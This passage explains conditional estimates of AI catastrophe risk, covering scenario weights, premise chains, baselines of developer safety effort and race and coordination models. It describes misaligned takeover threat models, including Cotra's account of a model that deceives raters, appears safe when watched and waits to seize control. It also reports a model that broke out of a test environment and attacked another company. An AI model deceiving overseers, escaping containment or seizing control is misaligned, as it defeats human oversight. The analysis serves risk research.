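# Scenarios of AI developers' safety effort as conditions in AI risk estimates

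## What a conditional risk estimate is and what counts as safety effort

A conditional risk estimate is the probability of an outcome, assuming that a stated scenario holds. Some people who study the dangers of advanced AI prefer such estimates to a single figure because they think the danger depends heavily on how AI developers behave. They describe several scenarios in which developers are more or less careful, and estimate the chance of a catastrophe in each. Anyone who wants a single figure can average the estimates, weighting each by how likely its scenario is.

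The practice draws on two older ones, forecasting and scenario planning. Forecasters assign probabilities to events, while scenario planners test strategies against several plausible futures, often without estimating how likely each is. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, recommends using scenario planning alongside forecasting, arguing that neither AI experts nor skilled forecasters have predicted AI reliably. It cites a tournament in which domain experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction) debated for months but did not converge on the risk of human extinction from AI. Splitting such estimates into scenarios could show whether the two sides disagree about what developers will do or about what would happen as a result, though it would not settle the dispute.

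### Misalignment, takeover and automated research

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues objectives that the people who built it did not intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition and distinguishes misalignment from loss of control, since a misaligned system may stay under control if the safeguards around it are good enough.

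Misaligned takeover happens if safeguards are inadequate and AI systems with unintended goals gain lasting control over humanity. The usual argument for worrying about it is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a capable system that plans ahead has a reason to gather resources and resist correction. As *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes, people typically use "loss of control" over AI to mean this kind of takeover, although humans could also lose control in other ways, for instance by delegating decisions until nobody can oversee them.

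Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the strength and direction of the evidence. It cannot be converted into a probability like the percentages used below, which come from judgment.

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI developers by writing code, running experiments and eventually designing their own successors. It could shorten the time people have to notice and fix problems. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes this point about any rapid rise in capability, and adds that a small lead in calendar time may then amount to a large advantage over competitors. Takeoff length, as used in the comparison of plans discussed later, is the time from an AI that automates coding to an AI capable of takeover. Handoff is the point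 at which people let AI systems run AI development and safety work.

Making a system safer can take extra money or time, or reduce its capability. Carlsmith and others call this burden an "alignment tax". A company with rivals close behind has a reason to avoid it, and if one company does, the pressure on the others grows. The same technical problem could therefore end well or badly, depending on whether developers can bear the burden of solving it. Developers' care may matter little if alignment turns out to be easy, since hurried developers may manage it too, or if it is nearly impossible, since even careful developers may fail. Care makes the most difference when the difficulty lies between these extremes.

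### What developers spend, and what lets them spend it

Safety effort is the staff, computing power and time that a developer devotes to reducing risk, along with the progress it gives up to do so. For example, researchers may test a model for deceptive behaviour instead of improving a product, and chips may run those tests instead of training the next model.

A developer can give up far more in time and forgone progress. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a responsible company whose competitors would overtake it within one to twelve months. By default, the company keeps raising the capability of its systems until they could automate AI research and continuing safety work. It then pauses and spends most of its lead on making those systems trustworthy enough for a handoff. Spending lead time on safety work instead of on staying ahead is called burning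 the lead. Redwood Research's *planning for extreme ai risks*, which plans for an imaginary company called Magma, goes further and includes letting a competitor overtake the company as a possible endpoint. Another possible endpoint is a coordinated pause of, say, more than four months.

A published promise to do such things is weaker evidence of effort than the spending itself, because a developer gives up very little until it has to keep the promise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists company safety frameworks, including versions from OpenAI and Meta that would halt development at a "critical" level of risk. It also finds large differences between the frameworks in scope, thresholds and enforceability, few outside checks on compliance, and an uneven record on earlier voluntary commitments. Forecasters therefore cannot assume that developers will do what they have announced,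 which is a reason to estimate risk separately for more and less careful futures.

How much effort a developer can make depends partly on its surroundings. A conditioning variable is a feature of the world whose value the forecaster fixes before estimating the risk, and four of them recur in this field:

- Lead time is how long the leading developer or country could stop before a competitor caught up.
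- International coordination is the degree to which rival states agree to limit AI development and can check that the others comply.
- Government involvement is what states require of developers at home, from publishing a safety framework to slowing down.
- Safety staff and computing power are the people and chips that a developer assigns to reducing risk.

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, shows how the first three can change together. The project, a forecasting group, offers the scenario, subtitled "Plan A", as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox's summary describes a deal in which each country regulates its own companies and all can verify what the others are doing. According to Axios' *First look* (2026),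 the aim is to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. A developer inside such a deal could pause without falling behind, which is much of the benefit that a long lead would have given it.

Because these variables are linked, forecasters seldom vary them one at a time. They write scenarios that each fix several variables at once, often with a story. Later sections use the comparison of plans that accompanies *AI 2040*, which has its own risk estimates, as the main worked example.

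### Weights, risks and the overall figure

Each scenario needs two numbers. One is the conditional estimate, the risk if that scenario happens. The other is the scenario weight, the probability that it does happen. The rule that joins them is the law of total probability. If exactly one of the scenarios S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ will occur, then the probability of a catastrophe C is

P(C) = P(S₁) × P(C | S₁) + P(S₂) × P(C | S₂) + … + P(Sₙ) × P(C | Sₙ),

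where the vertical bar means "on the assumption that". The rule holds only if no two scenarios can both happen and if together they cover every possibility. A few written stories never cover everything, so a complete estimate includes a residual scenario: everything the named scenarios leave out, with a weight and a risk of its own.

Suppose there are just two futures. A forecaster gives a careful future a weight of 20% and a risk of 10%, and a rushed future a weight of 80% and a risk of 40%. The overall risk is

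0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.02 + 0.32 = 0.34, or 34%.

Nearly all of it, 32 of the 34 points, comes from the rushed future.

A second forecaster might also report 34% and believe something quite different. She thinks a careful future as likely as not, with a risk of 30%, and puts the risk in the rushed future at 38%:

0.50 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.38 = 0.15 + 0.19 = 0.34.

The two agree on the headline figure and on nothing beneath it. The first expects developers to rush and thinks it matters a great deal whether they do. The second is more hopeful about developers' conduct and doubts that conduct makes much difference. News that a careful future had become ten percentage points likelier would lower the first forecaster's overall risk by 3 points, to 31%, and the second's by only 0.8 of a point. (Neither figure shows what a policy of carefulness would achieve, since careful futures may be safer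 for other reasons too.)

The same arithmetic can be used to check estimates for consistency, because the overall figure must lie between the lowest and highest conditional estimates. With only two scenarios, the two risks and the overall figure also determine the weights. Someone who estimates the risk at 10% in the careful future, 40% in the other and 34% overall has implicitly given the careful future a weight of (40 − 34) / (40 − 10), or 20%.

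### Percentage points and odds

A fall in risk from 40% to 10% is a fall of 30 percentage points, or 75% of the original risk. Confusing the two measures can badly distort a comparison. For example, "cuts the risk by 10%" could mean a fall from 40% to 30% or from 40% to 36%.

Odds are a third way to express the same change. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p / (1 − p). A risk of 40% is 0.4 / 0.6, or odds of 2 to 3, and a risk of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Odds of o correspond to a probability of o / (1 + o).

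Odds are useful when a forecaster wants to apply the same improvement to very different starting risks. Subtracting 15 points from a risk of 10% gives an impossible negative number, whereas halving the odds always gives a valid probability:

| Starting risk | Odds | Odds after halving | New risk | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 1 to 18 | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| 40% | 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 15 |
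| 90% | 9 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 81.8% | 8.2 |

Multiplying the odds by a given factor changes the risk by the most percentage points when the starting risk is in the middle of the range. This fits the earlier idea that safety effort can achieve less when success or failure is already almost certain, but whether a real safety measure multiplies the odds by a constant is an empirical question.

Scenario weights apply to probabilities, not odds. Averaging the odds in the first example (0.2 × 1/9 + 0.8 × 2/3) gives about 0.56, which converts to a probability of nearly 36% instead of the correct 34%.

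### A chain of premises instead of a set of futures

Carlsmith, who wrote his report at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reached his estimate by a different route. He broke one path to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. By 2070, it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it (65%). There will be strong incentives to build them (80%). Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%). Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%). This will scale until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%), and that will amount to an existential catastrophe,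 one that destroys most of humanity's long-term prospects (95%). The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%.

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%.

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his premises because all of them must happen, whereas the contributions of scenarios are added because only one scenario happens. Each premise that is less than certain lowers the product, and Carlsmith warns that a long list may push the answer down merely because people hesitate to assign very high probabilities. He also warns that people may fail to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true, and so give the later ones too low a probability. When he used low-end and high-end values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

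He calls the product of the chain's probabilities a lower bound because a catastrophe could occur even if one of the premises was false. By the law of total probability, the total risk is his 5%, which covers the case in which every premise holds, plus the risk from the other 95% of possibilities. He suggests adding a percentage point or two for those, which implies a risk of roughly 1% to 2% if at least one premise is false.

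His estimate accounts for developers' care within its premises. He explains the 65% for damaging power-seeking partly by saying that the relevant actors differ widely in caution and that he is pessimistic about international coordination. Someone who expected an unusually careful industry would have to guess how much to change that number, and probably the numbers for the neighbouring premises.

An estimate can combine the two methods by using a separate chain of premises for each scenario. For example, we can keep Carlsmith's probabilities for the first three premises and the last, and use purely illustrative values for the fourth and fifth: 30% and 25% in a careful future, and 80% and 45% in a rushed one. Multiplying the probabilities in each chain gives a risk of about 1.5% in the careful future and 7.1% in the rushed one. If the careful future is given a weight of 20% and the rushed one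 80%, the overall risk is about 6%. This is close to Carlsmith's original figure, but the separate chains show how much of the risk depends on the assumption that developers will rush.

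## Fixing the outcome and the baseline of effort

Two forecasters can describe the same careful and rushed futures and still give estimates that can't be compared. One may be estimating the chance that most people die, and the other the chance that humans lose political control. They may also differ on whether they assume that a safety plan works or only that someone tries it. Forecasters can settle both points in a few sentences before giving any estimate, but several of the best-known estimates leave at least one open.

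### Which outcome

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, published estimates in 2023 that show how much the choice of outcome matters. He defined a takeover as an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build systems that share human values or care much about helping people.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate in 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI | 20% |
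| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within those ten years | 46% |

These outcomes overlap. Takeovers account for 11 of the 20 points in the second row, and other causes, such as more destructive wars, for the remaining 9. The 46% consists of the 22 points for takeover, those 9 points, and another 15 for failures such as a permanent dystopia. Christiano therefore expected many takeovers to leave most people alive, and more than half of the irreversible failures to happen without a takeover. Even the 20% is not an estimate of extinction, since by "most" he meant more than half. (He told readers to treat all these figures as having "0.5 significant figures".)

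A future that escapes all three outcomes may still fall well short of a great one. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project recalls a tabletop exercise in which developers aligned their AI systems, but the US president then became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. A forecaster who counts only misaligned takeovers as failures would record that game as a success.

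The choice of outcome can also change which plan looks best, because some safety measures give governments more power over AI. Kokotajlo argues that *AI 2040*'s Plan A makes dictatorship less likely because slower progress stops anyone from building a decisive lead and open research exposes hidden loyalties in AI systems. Someone who doubted this could agree with him about takeover and still prefer another plan.

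Estimates with similar labels can assume different levels of effort or measure different outcomes. Greenblatt (2025) estimated a 7% risk of takeover under a "Plan A" of strong international cooperation and a ten-year period for safety work. Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of "total catastrophe" under his own team's Plan A. The two may disagree about how hard alignment is, but their plans also differ, and "total catastrophe" may include more than takeover.

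### When the scenario starts and ends

A scenario also needs a start date. A company that gives a tenth of its computing power to safety starting today is in a different position from one that waits until its systems can automate AI research, though both might count as careful.

Starting an estimate at a late date implicitly excludes some futures. In *AI 2040*, the US and China make their deal in early 2029, before AI systems have fully automated AI research. Kokotajlo's median estimate for that automation is the end of 2028, which implies about an even chance that it arrives before such a deal could begin. An estimate that starts from the deal leaves out those futures, where developers have had the least time to prepare. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the US regulating its own companies first, partly because a breakthrough might come during the negotiations.

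A risk estimate also depends on its end date. Christiano's 22% for takeover combined 15% for takeover by AI systems that humans build with 7% for a later takeover by the smarter systems that those AIs build. A forecaster who stops counting when humans hand AI development over to AIs would miss most or all of that 7%.

### Attempted or achieved

Suppose that two rival countries might agree to inspect each other's data centres. A forecaster puts the risk of takeover at 10% if the inspections work for as long as the countries need them, and at 40% if the countries never try. If they sign an agreement and it collapses, she puts the risk at 45%. That is worse than never trying, because both sides have built more chips in the meantime and can race faster. (Kokotajlo worries about the same thing, and Plan A would have the countries destroy the newer data centres if the deal failed.) She thinks that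 60% of such agreements would hold. The risk if the countries attempt the plan is then

0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.24, or 24%.

The plan appears to cut the risk by 30 percentage points if the estimate assumes that it succeeds, but by only 16 if the estimate assumes only that it is attempted. A government deciding whether to open talks needs the second figure because it can't guarantee success. On these numbers, an attempt with less than a one-in-seven chance of success would increase the risk.

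A scenario's probability has to refer to the same condition as the risk it multiplies. If the countries have a 30% chance of attempting the plan, and the risk is 24% if they attempt it and 40% if they don't, the overall risk is 0.30 × 0.24 + 0.70 × 0.40, or about 35%. Multiplying the 30% chance of an attempt by the 10% risk after a success would incorrectly give an overall risk of 31%.

The AI Futures Project's exercises included failures of this kind. About ten of its roughly 100 games began with an informal agreement between the US and China to do something like Plan A, and left the players to work out the details. These games went better on average than the others. But in at least one, governments restricted computing power without making research transparent, and alignment research made little progress for several years. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned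 systems took over. Ten games are weak evidence about real probabilities, but they show that "given Plan A" can mean either an agreement in principle or a well-run programme. Kokotajlo's estimate of 15% could change considerably depending on which is meant. When the interviewer asked whether people would solve alignment with enough time, Kokotajlo said they probably would, but only "if we do Plan A really well".

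Forecasters can also go wrong by defining success or failure by the outcome itself. One commenter who debated Christiano's estimates put the risk at 95% or more if the governance of AI was "non-existent or mostly ineffective". The commenter later explained this condition as meaning that whatever measures people tried had proved insufficient for the actual danger. If the measures are insufficient, only luck can prevent a takeover, so a figure near 100% almost follows from the definition. Christiano's most comparable estimate was 50%, for a future without any policy effort. He thought the gap reflected a real disagreement about how hard the problem is, though part of it came from the different conditions.

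### Three baselines from 2022 and 2023

To estimate how much safety effort reduces risk, a forecaster needs to compare against a future with less of that effort. Three early descriptions of such a future differ in which safety efforts they still include.

Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, specified her scenario in the most detail. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), she imagined a company that trains one powerful model on many kinds of task, with people rating the results. She made three assumptions: AI companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this training method is enough to produce a model that can transform science, and the companies take only basic and obvious precautions against AI takeover. She argued that if all three hold, takeover is more likely than not.

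The argument starts from the fact that human raters make mistakes. A model that understands how people judge it can sometimes earn a higher rating by deceiving them than by being honest, so training favours a model that appears safe whenever people are watching. The company later uses many copies of the model for research that people can no longer follow. Seizing control then becomes the most reliable way for the model to secure high ratings, or to pursue almost any other goal it might have. If people caught and penalised an early attempt, the model might only learn to wait for a better opportunity.

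Under Cotra's "basic and obvious" precautions, raters reward helpful and ethical behaviour and penalise deceit. When researchers notice a problem, they change the training data or the ratings, retrain the model, and test it on cases they had held back. They do not train on the model's internal reasoning or use advanced methods to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Cotra adopted the assumptions about racing and precautions to isolate the problem, without claiming that they were true, so "more likely than not" was not her overall forecast.

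Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, assumed much more safety effort. *Success without dignity* (2023) describes a "minimal-dignity" future with essentially no further growth in the size or influence of the fields that work on existential risk from misaligned AI, and no very surprising discoveries from them. Karnofsky thought humanity had a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding takeover even then, by which he meant more than 10%, according to a footnote. This implies only that the risk is below 90%, which is compatible with Cotra's conclusion. The baseline includes the safety researchers already working in 2023, so anyone who uses it today has to say whether growth stops at the 2023 level or the present one. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), Karnofsky argued that modest additions to this future could each improve the odds, even if other efforts went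 badly.

Christiano came closest to estimating the risk with no effort at all, but his figures are easy to misquote because he revised them during the discussion. He first suggested a 50% chance of takeover with no policy effort and 22% with realistic efforts. He then corrected the 50% to cover only takeover by systems that humans build, if nobody made any effort to avoid it, through policy or otherwise. The matching unconditional figure was 15%. That figure averages over all the futures he expected, with whatever effort people would make in them, so it is not his estimate for a careful future.

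He added that if the lack of effort continued indefinitely, and nothing else went wrong, the chance of an eventual takeover might be 80–90%. Combined with the 50%, this implies roughly a 60–80% chance of a later takeover if the first one does not happen.

Each of these estimates reflects conditions at the time it was made. Karnofsky noted in 2023 that the most capable models had received only tiny amounts of reinforcement learning (training by reward). He considered this favourable but guessed that it would change for the worse. By July 2026 Kokotajlo was discussing a real incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. He judged loss of control more likely than not "under current conditions". His baseline is developers' actual conduct in 2026, so his estimate is not simply an update of Christiano's 50%. A closer counterpart is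 Greenblatt's Plan E, which assumes almost no dedicated effort and puts the risk of takeover at 75%.

### Whether "no effort" describes a possible future

Christiano remarked that his own condition, "no effort", did not seem to be a fully coherent counterfactual. Companies need some control over their systems to sell them, since few customers would pay for a model that erratically deletes their code. If a forecaster assumes that companies take no measures to keep AI systems under control, they may have no product, and perhaps no AI powerful enough to take over. But if she keeps the measures that customers demand, some effort remains, and its effect on the risk of takeover is part of what she is trying to estimate.

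The difficulty would be small if commercial safety and the prevention of takeover were separate, because a forecaster could then remove one and keep the other. Cotra makes a similar distinction, arguing that basic training can fix the everyday faults that would make a model commercially or politically unacceptable without affecting the danger of takeover.

Karnofsky found the line less clear. *Success without dignity* suggests that companies might invest heavily in accurate ratings, studying the internal workings of their models and using AI systems to supervise one another, all for reasons unrelated to existential risk. They might also search hard for dangerous behaviour because they fear lawsuits. Christiano also thought companies might avoid AI takeover simply by trying to make a good product, perhaps with modest concern from their staff.

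If they are right, "effort to avoid takeover" differs from product development largely in motive, and two companies that run the same tests for different reasons face the same risk from their models. The objection therefore rules out literally zero effort as a condition and weakens any baseline that depends on why people act, but it still allows a low baseline that describes what they do. Cotra's routine is such a baseline, and it is coherent whether or not her conclusion is correct. Christiano's 50% remains useful as a rough sign that he thought effort mattered a great deal, but it is a poor starting point for measuring the benefit of a particular plan.

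### A floor of effort that others can check

The remedy is to replace "no effort" with the lowest level of effort that the forecaster considers realistic, and to state it in terms that somebody could observe. *AI 2040*'s comparison, for instance, uses a floor of 1% for safety resources. An invented but fuller version might read:

> From January 2027 until AI systems can do all the work of AI research, the leading developer spends between 0.5% and 2% of its research computing power on detecting or preventing takeover. It tests each new model for deception before release. It never delays a release by more than two weeks because of the results, and no government requires it to do more.

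The upper limit on effort matters as much as the lower limit. A scenario in which a developer spends "at least 1%" also includes a developer that spends 30%, so an estimate for it would mix cases where the developer is careless with cases where it is careful.

Spending alone can give a misleading picture of a company's safety effort. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* contrasts leaders who press for progress on alignment with leaders who reply, "We have a big safety team, what more do you want?" Companies with either kind of leader might report the same number of safety staff. The invented baseline therefore includes release delays, which show what a company gives up when a test goes badly. Karnofsky's imagined industry standard suggests other observable signs, such as whether reputable outsiders have tried to break through the company's security and whether the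 company has publicly explained why it believes its system is aligned.

Finally, the forecaster needs a rule for counting work that serves both safety and sales, and must apply it in every scenario. If one company counts all its training on human ratings as safety work and another counts only research on AI takeover, the first might report 20% safety effort and the second 1% for the same activities.

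## Choosing the variables and stating how each lowers risk

After fixing the outcome and the baseline, the forecaster chooses which features of the world to vary. Each conditioning variable needs a unit, an explanation of how increasing it would lower the risk, and some idea of when it would not. Without that explanation, a forecaster may assume that a variable such as government involvement always helps, when some forms of it could do harm.

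In a later essay, Carlsmith offers a simple picture in which a developer can safely build AI systems up to a certain level of capability. Safety research raises that level, better risk evaluation shows the developer how close it is to the level, and restraint keeps the developer from going past it. If a forecaster can't say which of these three a variable would improve, the variable probably doesn't belong in the estimate.

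### Lead time

Months are the natural unit for lead time, but the forecaster has to say which company is ahead and of which rival. A company might be two months ahead of its nearest domestic rival and ten months ahead of the best foreign one. The forecaster also has to estimate the lead at the time the company might stop, which today's lead may not predict well. Advances leak between companies through products, new hires, conversations and hacking, which can shorten a lead. But if a rival progresses mainly by stealing the leader's models and methods, the rival also slows down when the leader stops, so the lead lasts longer than its length in months suggests.

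A company that uses its lead to pause for safety work has to choose how capable its AI systems should be when it pauses. If it waits, its AI systems can do more of the safety work, and its researchers can study systems closer to the ones they worry about. But those systems are also more dangerous to run. The company also has to decide how much of the lead to use. If it plans to put AI systems in charge, it needs to keep some time in reserve, because those systems will still have to make their successors safe while competitors catch up. A nine-month lead might therefore allow a pause of only six or seven months.

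Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a way to work out whether such a pause helps. Gan separates two kinds of danger. State hazard comes from using a system of a given capability, and it accumulates every month. Step hazard comes from training a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows, so it accumulates with each gain in capability. A pause stops step hazard but not state hazard, and safety research during the pause builds knowledge that reduces both. If the total hazard over the whole period is H, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

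Suppose that H would be 1 without a pause, which means a risk of 63%, and that the paused systems start with a state hazard of 0.01 a month. In Gan's illustrative calibration, six months of safety research multiply any later hazard by about 0.60. The pause itself adds about 0.05, so

H = 0.05 + 0.60 × 1 = 0.65, and the risk is 1 − e^(−0.65), or 48%.

If the developer learned nothing in the six months, H would instead be 0.06 + 1 = 1.06, and the risk would rise to 65%. Extra time lowers the risk only if people learn enough in that time to outweigh the danger of the systems they already have.

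### What a lead does in a race

A lead can lower the risk even if nobody pauses, because a developer that is well ahead has less reason to skimp on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a simple game. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

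Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It then succeeds with a probability of almost s − Δ, so competing is worth about s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. The runner-up therefore gives way if

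s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. The risk of disaster is then 1 − Δ/e when Δ is less than e, and zero otherwise.

With enmity e = 0.5 and a lead of Δ = 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, at which the runner-up gets 0.2 whether it competes or gives way. The risk is then 60%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises safety to 0.8 and cuts the risk to 20%. Halving the enmity to 0.25 while leaving the lead at 0.2 has the same effect, because safety and risk depend only on the ratio of lead to enmity.

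Δ measures a lead by how much safety the runner-up would have to sacrifice to catch up. To convert a lead in months into Δ, a forecaster would need to know how much time a developer could save by skipping precautions. If skipping all of them would save ten months, a two-month lead corresponds to a Δ of 0.2 and a risk of 60%. If it would save only five months, the same lead corresponds to a Δ of 0.4 and a risk of 20%.

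The game also leaves out much of what AI risk researchers care about. Each team chooses once, the higher score always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Teams can't pause, make a deal or do research that makes safety easier to achieve. The percentages illustrate how lead and hostility might interact, but they are unsuitable as estimates for real companies.

Later models relax some of these assumptions and reach several different conclusions, including about how the teams' knowledge of capabilities affects risk. In the original game, this knowledge raises the risk. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the risk is 50% if neither team knows any capabilities, and 67% if each knows its own or both know everything. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) reports a more mixed result. States that learn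 they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small advantage makes victory much more likely. Armstrong and colleagues had assumed the most decisive race possible, since the team with the higher score always won.

The conduct of the team that is behind also matters more in later work. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states are nearly level and neither fears a catastrophe enough, both race. If both fear it enough, both pause, though in some cases each will do so only if it trusts the other. In other cases, the leader pauses while the laggard races, hoping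 to overtake it. A long lead then makes the leader careful, but the laggard's racing still risks a catastrophe.

How a laggard behaves may depend on the size of the gap. In the model behind *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is close to the leader and very hostile to it will gamble on a risky technology, whereas a weaker one holds off unless it catches up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players of a simplified game may not resemble company executives, but the result is a reason for a scenario to describe the second-placed developer as well as the first.

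Another recent model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), has two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. In some equilibria, the leading firm races until it is a certain distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. It pauses purely to protect its future profits. But if the danger is small relative to those profits, the only equilibrium of this type is for both firms to race. A forecaster who relies on this mechanism also assumes that the firms know how dangerous their systems are.

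### International coordination

Coordination has no single natural unit. One useful measure is the share of the world's AI computing power under limits that other countries can check. Another is the number of days it would take to detect a violation and respond to it. If two agreements both cover 95% of computing power, but violations take six months to detect under one and a week under the other, the first offers much less protection.

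Coordination lets developers hold back without falling behind, and Gan's model shows how large the benefit could be. It follows competing laboratories from an AI that automates coding to one that surpasses human experts in every field, and compares several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| One rule for all, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
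| One rule for all, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

If one laboratory adopted the slower pace alone, its rivals would slow down only partly, and the risk would fall much less. These figures illustrate a mechanism and do not measure its real size. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and had to assume many of the other inputs. The 6% also requires laboratories to cut capability research to 0.06% of their computing power, nearly halting it.

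An agreement can fail because its members can't observe each other's actions well enough. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, each of two firms would like to stop racing if its rival stops too. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually do. If they detect this too slowly, neither can count on the other to follow in time, and racing until disaster becomes a possible equilibrium. Faster detection does not always help, because it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. If the firms only partly trust each other, this can undermine an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once.

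Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises similar worries about a verified deal between the US and China. It considers highly reliable verification very difficult, especially if a country that wants to cheat can use millions of human-expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses. After detecting a violation, the other countries would still have to destroy the violator's computing power. Even a few days' delay might be too long if the violator had prepared to defend its data centres or had secretly disabled shutdown mechanisms in the chips. An estimate of risk under a "verified agreement" should therefore state how quickly other countries could act on a violation.

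Some agreements would go further and require developers to publish their research. In Gan's model, complete and immediate publication slows laboratories to the coordinated pace even without a speed limit, because none of them can get ahead. In the race game, public information is more limited, and teams learn how capable their rivals are but not how to match them. In practice, publication would be delayed and companies would keep some findings private, so part of the incentive to race would return.

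Coordination and lead time also affect each other. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, examine a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead is very valuable, the gap between the rivals determines whether such a pact can prevent a race. A forecaster who gives one scenario a longer lead may therefore also need to change the chance of an agreement in that scenario.

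### Government involvement

"Government involvement" covers at least three policies that could push the risk in different directions: regulating domestic companies, taking over AI development, and acting against foreign rivals. A single scale from low to high would hide these differences, so each policy needs its own entry.

Domestic regulation can usefully be measured by how many months a government could make every company in the country delay. The company in the earlier example leads its domestic rival by two months and its foreign rival by ten. Acting alone, it can stop for two months before someone overtakes it. If the government makes the domestic rival stop too, the company can stop for ten. Regulation has then lengthened the usable lead by eight months without making any company technically better.

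Regulation that doesn't affect speed may achieve less. Gan discusses the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, audits can lower the risk by increasing safety effort, but every laboratory still gains just as much from going faster. Governments may also hesitate to impose delays if they fear losing to another country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they find falling behind unacceptable.

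The forecaster needs to describe a state-run project more than quantify it, stating who can stop the project, what evidence would lead them to do so, and how many separate projects remain in the country. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes what such a project could include. Technical staff and leaders could both trigger an emergency pause, and a board of experts could refuse to let the project train a new model. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint. The state might also protect models against theft by other countries, which companies may be unable to do alone. This protection would help preserve a lead.

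State control does not guarantee any of these features. A government would probably start such a project to build powerful AI before its adversaries. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless or insecure project could damage national security more than leaving development to companies would. Merging companies removes domestic competition, which lowers the risk in most versions of the race game, but it could also convince another country to start a rival project.

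Action against rivals, such as restricting their access to chips or sabotaging their data centres, has a more obvious unit, the number of months it sets them back. It can lengthen the lead and so allow more safety work, but it may also make rivals more hostile. Suppose that such action doubles the lead in the race game from 0.2 to 0.4. The risk would fall from 60% to 20% if the enmity stayed at 0.5, but would remain at 60% if the enmity also doubled, to 1. The target might also retaliate, or refuse to take part in a later agreement. Carlsmith mentions a possible regime in which states restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that goes too far. The threat would then be a form of coordination, and a forecaster who entered it under both coordination and government involvement would count its benefit twice.

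### Safety staff and computing power

For this variable, the forecaster can record the number of full-time safety researchers and the share of research computing power they use. The share shows the company's priorities, but the absolute amount matters too. If a company's research computing power doubles and the safety share stays at 5%, its safety researchers have twice as much computing power as before.

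More people and chips should produce more knowledge about safety each month, though probably not in proportion. Gan assumes that half of the learning at a baseline share of 5% would happen without any dedicated computing power, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share. At a share of 25%, learning is then

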